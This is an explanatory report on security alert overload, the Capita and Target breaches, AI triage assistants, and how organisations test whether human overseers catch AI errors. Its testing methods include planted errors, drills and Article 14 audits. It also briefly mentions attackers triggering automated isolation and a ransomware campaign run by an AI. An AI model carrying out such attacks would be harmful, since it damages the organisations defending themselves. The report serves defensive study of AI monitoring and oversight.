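### How many alerts a team investigates

Companies that sell security software paid for most recent surveys of alert volume, and reports of large backlogs help them sell it. CIO Dive reports that the Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners in North America for Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, surveyed 250 people, and its *State of AI in the SOC 2026* and Expert Insights'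 *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) report the findings.

| Survey | Alerts per day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon, for Crogl | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 2,992 | 63% ("unaddressed") |
| Prophet Security | Median about 100, mean close to 1,000 | 28% |

The gap between Prophet's median and mean shows how far a few very large organisations can raise an average, so a typical team may receive far fewer alerts than the Ponemon and Vectra figures suggest.

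It is also unclear what respondents mean by "investigate". TechSpective reports that the average organisation in the Ponemon survey had seven people to manage its alerts and investigated 37% of them. That is about 1,600 investigations a day, or 229 per person, which leaves about two minutes for each if all seven work an eight-hour shift every day. In Prophet's survey, a thorough investigation took an average of 75 minutes, a pace at which seven people could finish about 45 a day, or 1% of the alerts. Many of the investigations in the Ponemon survey must therefore be brief checks or work done by software.

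SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) estimates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 analysts. It cites the 2025 SANS survey, which found that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, and reports that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's AI platform to illustrate its recommendations.

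The surveys agree that teams leave many alerts unread, but not on how many. The unread share also does not measure how many attacks a team misses, since most alerts are false when attacks are rare. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. That figure includes anyone who could recall at least one such case, so it does not measure how dangerous the average unread alert is.

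### Capita, March 2023

A correct, clearly worded alert went unread during a breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions and other services for many organisations. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructs the attack.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 8.00 a.m. | Within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file, detection software sends the centre a high-priority alert |
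| Just over four hours after gaining access | The attacker controls an administrator account |
| 24 March, 6.07 p.m. | The centre isolates the laptop, 58 hours after the alert |
| 28 March | Staff remove the file, a scan finds nothing more, and the laptop goes back into use |
| 31 March | Capita realises that it is the victim of a ransomware attack |

The attacker stole data on more than 6.6 million people. Capita admitted the ICO's findings and agreed to pay £14 million.

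Capita aimed to respond to 95% of alerts at this priority within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it responded that quickly to between 19% and 29% of them each month. Capita told the ICO that it had been dealing with unusually many alerts, and high-priority alerts had indeed doubled. But it had responded to an even smaller share within an hour in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. The centre often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for an organisation of Capita's size. Managers knew about the problem and had approved money in January to fix it.

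Capita also said its software had stopped the malicious script automatically. The ICO pointed out that Capita's earlier accounts had not mentioned this, and that the script had still run long enough to download two tools that often precede ransomware. The alert stayed at the second-highest priority. The centre could not isolate the laptop automatically, so the attacker kept access until a person acted.

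The ICO believed that isolating the laptop within an hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to one device. That is plausible, although the attacker might have found another way in. Isolating the laptop after 58 hours did not help much. The clean scan on 28 March was accurate, but it covered only that laptop, and the attacker was already elsewhere. Under Capita's written procedure, staff were supposed to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone did.

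Target's team also had time to act. Starting on 30 November 2013, its detection software raised an alert each time the thieves installed the program to send out the card data. The data began to leave on 2 December. Staff did not react to the alerts, and they had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. The US Department of Justice alerted the company on 12 December. The thieves took information on as many as 110 million customers. Senate staff compiled this account from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its investigation, so the details are less certain than Capita's.

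One possible reason staff did not act is that the alert used the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate report suggests that they may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often.

### What an AI assistant does with an alert

AI could shorten the wait that proved so costly at Capita by collecting evidence, proposing a verdict or closing the alert itself. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that does the first two. In one real case, an alert reported that a computer on the network had contacted a suspicious website. The assistant then worked as follows:

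1. It retrieved the network records of the contact.
2. It looked up the website's reputation and found that 17 of 95 security products flagged it as malicious.
3. It searched other logs for the computer's internal address.
4. It used that address to identify the device, and then its owner.
5. It wrote a report that called the computer "likely compromised" and recommended isolating it.

Doing this by hand means moving between several programs that do not exchange data. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued similar help with unfamiliar logs and writing reports. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described automating the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

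Closing alerts automatically saves the most work. Banstola and colleagues cite AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and suppresses alerts that look harmless. It cut the workload in a real centre by more than 60%. If the average organisation in the Ponemon survey suppressed 60% of its 4,330 alerts, 1,732 would remain, and the same 1,600 investigations would cover 92% of them.

The improvement would be real only if the suppressed alerts were harmless. Analysts who routinely close a certain kind of alert without much thought teach the AI to do the same, and then no one sees those alerts. If the AI only proposes a verdict, a tier-1 analyst can disagree with it, but rare errors are hard to catch when nearly every proposal is right.

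Many centres have not decided how staff should use these tools. In Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 people, 36% had made AI part of a defined workflow, and another 43% used it outside one. Crowley warns that analysts may accept results they cannot check. The concern is reasonable, even though SANS sells training that would teach analysts to check them. In Boughton and Reid's survey, which covered machine learning rather than chatbots, 84% said AI reduced irrelevant alerts, but only 19% had a high degree of trust in its recommendations, and 57% had received no formal training in it.

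### Time saved and errors caught

Banstola and colleagues tested their assistant on eight real tickets, processing each once by hand and once with the AI. They report that the AI cut processing time by about 40%, but their figures add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the AI, a saving of 36%.

The order of the two attempts strongly affected the measured time savings, because whoever handled a ticket the second time already knew the case. The AI appeared to cut handling time by 56% when the manual attempt came first, but by only 4% when the AI attempt came first. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. The four tickets first handled manually took an average of 15.9 minutes, and the four first handled with the AI took 10.0, or 37% less. These were different tickets, though, and with only four in each group, one set may have been easier. The testers had also built the tool.

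The paper describes one error in detail. An alert warned of a possible attack on a web server's database, and the assistant called it malicious because the alert's signature matched and the sender had a bad reputation. It recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to examine the traffic itself, which was a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse" in its file name. The assistant then changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Without the analyst, the centre might have taken a working server offline unnecessarily. The paper does not report how often the assistant was wrong, or whether the testers ever accepted a wrong verdict.

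*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of research, describes a larger field study of 45 analysts who had access to GPT-4 for ten months. They made 3,090 queries, mainly to understand evidence and gather context. Each analyst averaged about seven queries per month, so the tool was a small part of their work. The study did not directly measure whether their investigations became more accurate.

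Vendors promote larger-scale results. The same review describes a randomised trial of Microsoft's security assistant in which 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate with the AI. Microsoft ran the trial itself, participants knew whether they had the AI, and nobody has independently replicated the result. Novices also have more to gain than experienced analysts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports a test of one company's product, Dropzone AI, with 148 participants and two cases. With the AI, 97% reached the right conclusion in one case and 85% in the other, compared with 68% and 63% without it, and they worked 45% and 61% faster. The Alliance, an industry body, also says the AI protected analysts from fatigue, because the thoroughness of their investigations fell less between the first case and the second. But two cases are much less work than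 a full shift, and the second case may have been harder. If the AI was right in both cases, the test cannot show whether analysts would have caught a mistake.

Together, these studies make it likely that assistants save time on routine alerts. Unlike the experiments on doctors, none of them measured how people perform when the AI's advice is wrong.

Researchers have also begun to test AI agents without an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent starts from one alert and must search a working SIEM system for evidence. The paper calls the use of such agents for first-line triage "largely underexplored". *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests language models on a junior analyst's tasks. It assumes that the evidence is intact and accessible, although a real intruder may have deleted or altered it.

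### Which actions to automate

Some responses cannot wait for an analyst. The ICO quotes joint US and UK advice that critical infrastructure organisations should "immediately isolate affected systems" if they detect possible ransomware. Whether software should isolate systems without approval depends on how easily staff can undo it and how much time they have.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Harm if the software is wrong | Sensible default |
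|---|---|---|---|
| Gather logs and identify the owner | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Automatic |
| Isolate one office laptop | Yes, within minutes | One person cannot work | Automatic, and an analyst confirms afterwards |
| Isolate a payment server | Yes, but lost sales stay lost | Customers cannot pay | A person approves |
| Delete files or wipe a machine | Only from a backup | Lost data and evidence | A person approves |
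| Close an alert | Yes, but nobody has a reason to | An intrusion continues unseen | Automatic only if people recheck some |

Closing an alert can be one of the hardest of these actions to reverse, although it looks like the safest. It interrupts nothing, so no one complains when the decision is wrong, whereas the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will call the help desk within minutes.

Time matters because an intruder can spread while the software waits for approval. The earlier rule for alert thresholds therefore needs one more factor, the chance that the attack spreads during the wait. If the approver always decides correctly, acting automatically is better when

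*chance the alert is real × chance the attack spreads during the wait × loss if it spreads > chance the alert is false × cost of a false containment*

The SANS paper cites an average "breakout time" of 48 minutes from the security company CrowdStrike, meaning the time attackers take to get from the first machine to another. If breakout times follow an exponential distribution, as review times did in the earlier queue calculation, 19% of attackers will break out during a ten-minute wait and 71% during an hour's wait.

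Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real and an attack that spreads costs $1 million. Waiting ten minutes for approval then costs an average of $19,000. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs perhaps $200 in lost work, which averages $180 per alert because 90% of such alerts are false, so the software should act at once. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $500,000, the average is $450,000, and a person should decide. Isolating the server automatically would be worthwhile only if the alert had at least about a 73% chance of being real.

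Faster attacks lower that threshold. If the average breakout time fell to 24 minutes, 34% of attackers would break out within ten minutes, and isolating the server automatically would be worthwhile at a probability of about 60%. The organisation would then have to accept more outages from false alarms or approve requests faster. TechSpective reports that in 2025 attackers had an AI carry out the reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft on its own in a large ransomware campaign, the first documented case of its kind. The 48-minute average covers attacks in general, so it does not show how much AI has sped them up.

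Many response targets are already too slow to stop an average attacker from reaching a second machine. The ICO found that 16 other security services aimed to respond to high-priority alerts within 15 minutes to four hours, with an average target of 68 minutes. A team that takes 68 minutes will usually be too late to stop this spread, though it may still prevent the theft of data. At Capita, the attacker took four hours to gain control of an administrator account.

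When isolating a device is easy to reverse, a security operations centre can isolate it first and have an analyst review the decision afterwards. The analyst no longer has to approve the isolation in time, but has to be careful about lifting it, because a device can pass a scan while the attacker is still in the network, as Capita's laptop did.

Attackers can also disrupt a company by manipulating its automated responses. Enriquez (2026) examines this risk in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* and calls for safeguards that take account of the privileges involved. An attacker who knows what triggers automatic isolation could set it off on hundreds of machines without breaking into them. A limit on how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would reduce the damage. But a fast-spreading real attack would reach the same limit, and the one or two analysts on duty would have to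 decide whether to exceed it.

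## How to keep detection high and test whether a team catches errors

Capita's security centre had too few analysts on duty and left an alert unread. More staff would probably have helped there, but they help less when operators look at the right evidence and still miss the error. Researchers have proposed many remedies for such misses but tested most of them on students or in simulators, so the benefit on a real ward or trading floor is uncertain. An organisation that adopts a remedy therefore needs to check whether its own team improves. Airports do this by planting false threats in the daily work and counting how many their staff find.

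### Shorter watches

Detection can start to fall within minutes, so one remedy is to relieve operators before they tire. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, writes that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

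In a laboratory test, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the others worked straight through. Detection did not decline over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect it. However, screeners without breaks reported more distress.

Buser then let 22 screeners work in sessions of up to 60 minutes during a four-month airport trial. Across about 250,000 images, their detection of planted threats declined over a session only when they screened many images a minute. An earlier airport study found the same pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes, with detection falling by 2 percentage points. Buser suggests extending the time limit to 30 or 40 minutes.

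The airport trial probably understates the decline, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. They stopped after 35 minutes on average, so the longest sessions came from people who felt able to continue. Screeners have to judge every bag, as fraud reviewers judge every case. A trader watching an algorithm may go hours without having to decide anything, so the trial provides little evidence about that kind of work.

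Short watches are expensive unless operators do other useful work during their breaks. With 20 minutes on and 10 off, an employer needs three people to cover two screens. At each handover, the next operator must also learn which alerts are still open. Limiting the number of cases per minute may improve detection more than limiting the length of the watch. Choosing the right people may also help more, because differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in detection, while time on watch, workload and the other measured conditions together explained less than 2%.

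### Returning the task to manual control

If people stop checking a task because a machine always does it, occasionally having them do it themselves might restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine instruments. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. Both approaches improved monitoring.

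This required ten minutes of manual work in ninety, or less in the group where only poor monitors took over. But limiting the manual work to poor monitors requires the employer to measure how well each person monitors.

An earlier experiment found no lasting harm from switching between manual and automated control. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), people switched every ten minutes and did no worse after taking a task back than before handing it over. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in performance.

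The same report describes one of the few experiments with a complete malfunction. As in the 1993 complacency experiment, the automation's reliability was either constant or changing, but the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability caught more faults after the shutdown but never reached the level of people used to changing reliability, so even a total failure did not fully break their habit of leaving the gauges unchecked.

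When an AI handles too many cases for people to take over, a team can have staff judge a sample with the AI's output hidden, such as 20 cases a shift. A bank's staff cannot process a million payments themselves, for example, and nobody can take over from an algorithm that sends thousands of orders a minute. The staff's judgements would also give the organisation an independent record for spotting a malfunction.

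### Warnings and first-hand experience of failure

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to play clinicians and classify images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI. Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students who were told that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. In a later experiment, a general warning also helped somewhat, but warned students who used the AI still made more errors than students who worked without it.

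Students in the experiment judged which of two colours was more common, a task they could do well unaided. If a warning does not restore people's unaided performance on such a task, it is unlikely to do so in radiology. The experiment also lasted one sitting, whereas a nurse may see the same warning every day for a year and stop reading it.

Experiencing a failure in training may work better than hearing about one. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had experienced the errors later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. The experience reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

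In the 1992 flight experiment, people were more watchful only when the automation's reliability changed. Frequent failures alone did not help, since people were no more watchful when the automation missed a constant 44% of faults than when it missed a constant 12.5%. A trainer should therefore let the AI work well for a while before making it fail, so that trainees are used to relying on it by then.

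Such training can also make people trust an AI too little. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail at the start became less likely to follow it, and other work in which early failures made people reluctant to use an AI at all. A hospital that shows trainees only failures may lose the benefit of a good system.

### Judging first, confidence scores and explanations

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, should reduce anchoring and make it harder to save effort by agreeing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice, including having them decide first. Participants in these conditions followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced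 overreliance most.

The evidence for judging first is mixed. Doing so did not protect people from the failing AI in the heart-sound experiment, and it may make people cling to their first answer when the AI is right, which would fit the dermatologists who rejected most good advice. It also takes time. If recording a judgement takes 30 seconds, a reviewer with 120 cases a day spends an hour on it. An organisation could reduce this time by requiring a first judgement only for a random sample and for the cases where an error would do most harm.

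A confidence score is meant to direct operators to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people shown the score adjusted their trust to match it, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The score can be more useful for deciding whether the AI or a person handles a case, as in the fact-checking experiment where people checked only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

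Confidence scores give little protection against a malfunction, because they come from the system that has malfunctioned. A model that predicts patient deterioration but no longer receives blood results may report a low risk with high confidence. A separate check that the blood results have arrived would be more informative.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Vicente and Matute describe conflicting studies, including some in which explanations increased overreliance. They also describe a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

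In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clear description of their job. The study collected these opinions in workshops and did not measure whether acting on them helps people catch more errors.

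### Practice without the AI and surprise drills

Regular work without the AI should preserve the skills people need when it fails. Aviation offers some evidence about which skills need practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Hospitals and banks may likewise need to practise diagnosis more than procedures.

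Practicing without AI can harm real patients. If AI raises the share of colonoscopy patients in whom doctors find a growth by 9 percentage points, switching it off for one patient in ten means doctors miss growths in about 9 more of every 1,000 patients. For recorded material, such as scans or payments, the operator can decide without the AI and then see its answer before the decision takes effect. This takes longer, but every case still gets the AI's help.

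Drills test whether people can respond as a team, and aviation research shows why drills should come as a surprise. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that all of them had rehearsed, including a stall and an engine failure. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when an emergency came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly. Their training had taught them how to respond to an emergency they had identified, but had given them much less practice in recognising one.

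Varied drills may help operators recognise anomalies. In a simulator experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who had practised unpredictable, changing scenarios handled a later surprise better than pilots who had practised predictable ones.

A hospital that announces "AI failure day" and then switches the software off will learn whether staff know the backup procedure, but not whether they would notice a failure. To test that, it could run an exercise on simulated patients in which blood results stop updating without an alert. The organiser should record when somebody first voices doubt, when somebody reports it and when the team stops relying on the AI's scores. The exercise takes staff away from their work, so one person must be able to end it if a real emergency begins.

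### How airports plant threats

Drills are too rare to measure detection precisely. Seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs or test cases planted in real work, can supply many more observations. The best-documented example is threat image projection (TIP) in airport screening. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described its introduction at US checkpoints, where officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent and record their responses.

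Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of records from a European airport. The system works as follows:

1. Software picks a small share of bags at random, usually 1 to 4%, and 2.9% at this airport.
2. It takes an image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item from a library of about 1,000, and projects it at a random position in the X-ray image of the real bag.
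3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. If the threat was planted, the system says so at once and records a hit. The screener then inspects the same bag again without the false image.
5. If nothing was planted, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
6. If the screener clears a bag with a planted threat, the system records a miss.

The airport calculates each screener's hit rate, which is the share of planted threats they find over six months. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on it.

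A TIP score is useful only if it reflects how well people find real threats. To check this, the researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. The score distinguishes better screeners from worse ones, but it overstates how many real threats they would find, because planted images are easier to detect on average.

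### Whether planting improves detection

Planted threats should also make screeners better at finding real ones. They make threats less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and they give screeners feedback, which real threats almost never do. This cannot be tested with the airport records, because all the screeners worked with planted threats, leaving no comparison group. Hit rates rose over the four years, but screeners may simply have become familiar with the images.

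*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes laboratory experiments in which students searched for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planting extra targets raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without increasing false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, and so overlooked fewer targets, although they did not inspect more of each display.

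The benefit did not carry over to different targets. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the other Ts but no more of the Os. If a hospital plants only cases of missed infection, its nurses may get better at noticing infections but not internal bleeding.

The experiment also used planted targets much more often than airports do. Planted displays made up a quarter of the total and doubled the share with a target from 20% to 40%, so planting a threat in 3% of bags might have a smaller effect. But real bombs and guns are so rare at a checkpoint that even 3% makes such threats far more common. Only a trial that compares checkpoints with and without planted threats could measure the size of the effect.

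The paper's final experiment suggests that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not from feedback itself. In earlier studies, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at did not reduce it.

### Planting errors in other teams

A response team can plant three kinds of error, and each tests a different ability:

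| What the organisation plants | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| An event that the AI does not flag | An operator finds it without an alert |
| A wrong recommendation or a false alert | An operator rejects it |
| A run of wrong outputs | Somebody reports that the AI has become unreliable |

The heart-sound experiment showed that a team's high score on isolated errors is no evidence that it would recognise a malfunction.

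Planting errors uses staff time. Suppose the company with 1,009 security alerts a day, 9 of them real, adds 20 realistic but harmless attacks. The share of alerts that call for action rises from 0.9% to 2.8%, which may keep analysts more alert. But at ten minutes each, the planted attacks take 200 minutes a day that analysts could have spent on other alerts. A team that already leaves alerts unread should plant fewer, or the tests will cause it to miss real attacks.

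Staff can learn to recognise planted test cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists faults that make an image recognisable as false, such as a gun that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or a bomb that floats at an angle above neatly packed clothes. Screeners in that research considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. In a bank, a planted fraud might stand out because the customer has no earlier payments. Organisations should replace planted cases regularly, starting with those that almost everybody catches.

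Planted errors can also damage trust. Operators who feel tricked may blame the AI for errors that their employer inserted, or mistake a real emergency for another test. Telling staff that their employer plants errors, but not when, avoids some of this resentment. Revealing each planted error as soon as the operator has answered also helps, because staff can then treat anything not revealed as real.

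That rule creates a new problem. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted, even though their original reason for suspicion remains. Covert tests with real objects counter this habit by teaching screeners that a threat can be genuine. A security centre could get the same effect by hiring people to carry out real attacks on its network.

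The worst outcome is that somebody acts on a planted error. A false "low risk" score could lead a nurse to leave a patient who is deteriorating, and a planted trade could reach an exchange. A radiology department can avoid this by planting an old scan with a known diagnosis under an invented name. A trading firm can use a test copy of its system, with a hard block between the copy and the market. For urgent decisions about real patients, simulation is the better choice because the delay before the system reveals the error may do harm. The organisation also needs to remove planted cases from its records, or the AI may learn from them.

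### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a team catches all 30 errors that its employer planted. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this perfect score is

*chance of no misses = (1 − m)^number of planted errors*

A team that misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30 planted errors, so an employer who sees a perfect score can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%. As a rule of thumb, when a team catches every planted error, the upper limit on its miss rate with 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

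When a team catches some errors and misses others, the uncertainty is approximately

*margin of error = 1.96 × √[share caught × (1 − share caught) / number of planted errors]*

A team that catches 30 of 50 errors in a test has a measured detection rate of 60%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

| Planted errors | Highest plausible miss rate if the team misses none | Margin of error if it catches 60% |
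|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 18 points |
| 50 | 6% | 14 points |
| 100 | 3% | 10 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7 points |
| 400 | 0.75% | 5 points |

Halving the uncertainty in a measured detection rate takes four times as many planted errors. Showing that a remedy works takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the detection rate from 60% to 70%, an organisation needs about 360 planted errors before the remedy and 360 after it.

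The formula also holds only if each planted error is an independent test. If five operators get ten planted errors each, one very good or very poor operator affects ten of the 50 results. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the 50 errors provide only as much information as about 26 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 14 to 19 percentage points.

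Ranking individuals is harder than measuring a team. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first impression and at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, a screener had to see 93 planted threats in the first half-year for a reliability of 0.7, and 159 for 0.8. By the last half-year, the numbers were 189 and 324, because almost all screeners scored highly and their scores no longer distinguished them well. More than 80% of screeners had seen too few planted threats for a reliability of 0.8.

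Few response teams have that many cases. A fraud reviewer who sees 100 cases a day, 2% of them planted, needs ten working weeks to reach 100 planted cases. A hospital whose rapid response nurses get two deterioration alerts a day, 2% of them planted, would need about two years to reach 30. Such hospitals could pool their results or test teams on recorded cases, though staff who know they are being tested may try harder than usual.

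### What to measure besides the catch rate

A team can catch nearly every AI error and still make the results worse if it also overrides too many right answers. Suppose an AI is right in 170 of 200 test cases, or 85%. A suspicious team corrects 27 of the 30 errors, or 90%, but also replaces 42 right answers with wrong ones, which leaves 155 right answers, or 77.5%. Another team corrects only 24 errors but wrongly overrides just 17 right answers, and ends with 177, or 88.5%. An employer therefore has to count wrong overrides as well as correct ones, and weigh them by the harm they do.

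The employer should also test the AI alone and people alone on similar cases. Assigning cases at random to each arrangement is fairest, because otherwise the hardest cases tend to go to people.

In urgent work, an overall catch rate can include responses that came too late, so a hospital should report the share of events caught within the available time. For a malfunction, it should also count the wrong outputs that took effect before someone stopped using the AI. The test should include the end of the shift, when staff are most tired, and periods when they have other urgent work.

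Confidence and visible effort are poor substitutes for these measurements. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents doing programming work. Their ability to find defects varied widely from task to task, while their confidence hardly changed. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect. A manager who looked only at activity logs would have thought they were supervising carefully.

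### What Article 14 requires

Under the EU's AI Act (*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

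The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

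For remote biometric identification, the law also requires two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review places credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so much hospital software has until August 2028. The credit scoring entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so many fraud teams will not have to comply under that heading.

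Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires them to be aware of automation bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to resist it. A hospital could truthfully record that its staff know about automation bias even if they accept most of the AI's wrong recommendations. Even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored far lower when the advice was flawed.

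*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. With a checklist, an auditor checks whether overseers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and the auditor counts how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor who relies on one can certify oversight that does not work. Tests need people experienced in running experiments, the results may not apply in another setting, and the organisation may have to repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff.

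Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear, which seems too lenient for dangerous uses. A hospital with complete paperwork would give clear answers and so avoid the test, even if its staff caught only 20 of 50 planted errors. It would be safer to require some measurement wherever a missed error could kill someone, and to allow a checklist alone for less serious uses. The first paragraph of Article 14 offers some support for this, since it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

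Companies are preparing mostly by working through lists of questions. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for developers of hiring software. The questions help a company collect documents and find gaps in what its AI supplier has disclosed. The researchers leave quantitative evaluation to future work.

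Official standards could eventually specify how much testing is enough. The European Parliament reports that companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one such standard, on quality management. They also have little field research to draw on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their jobs.
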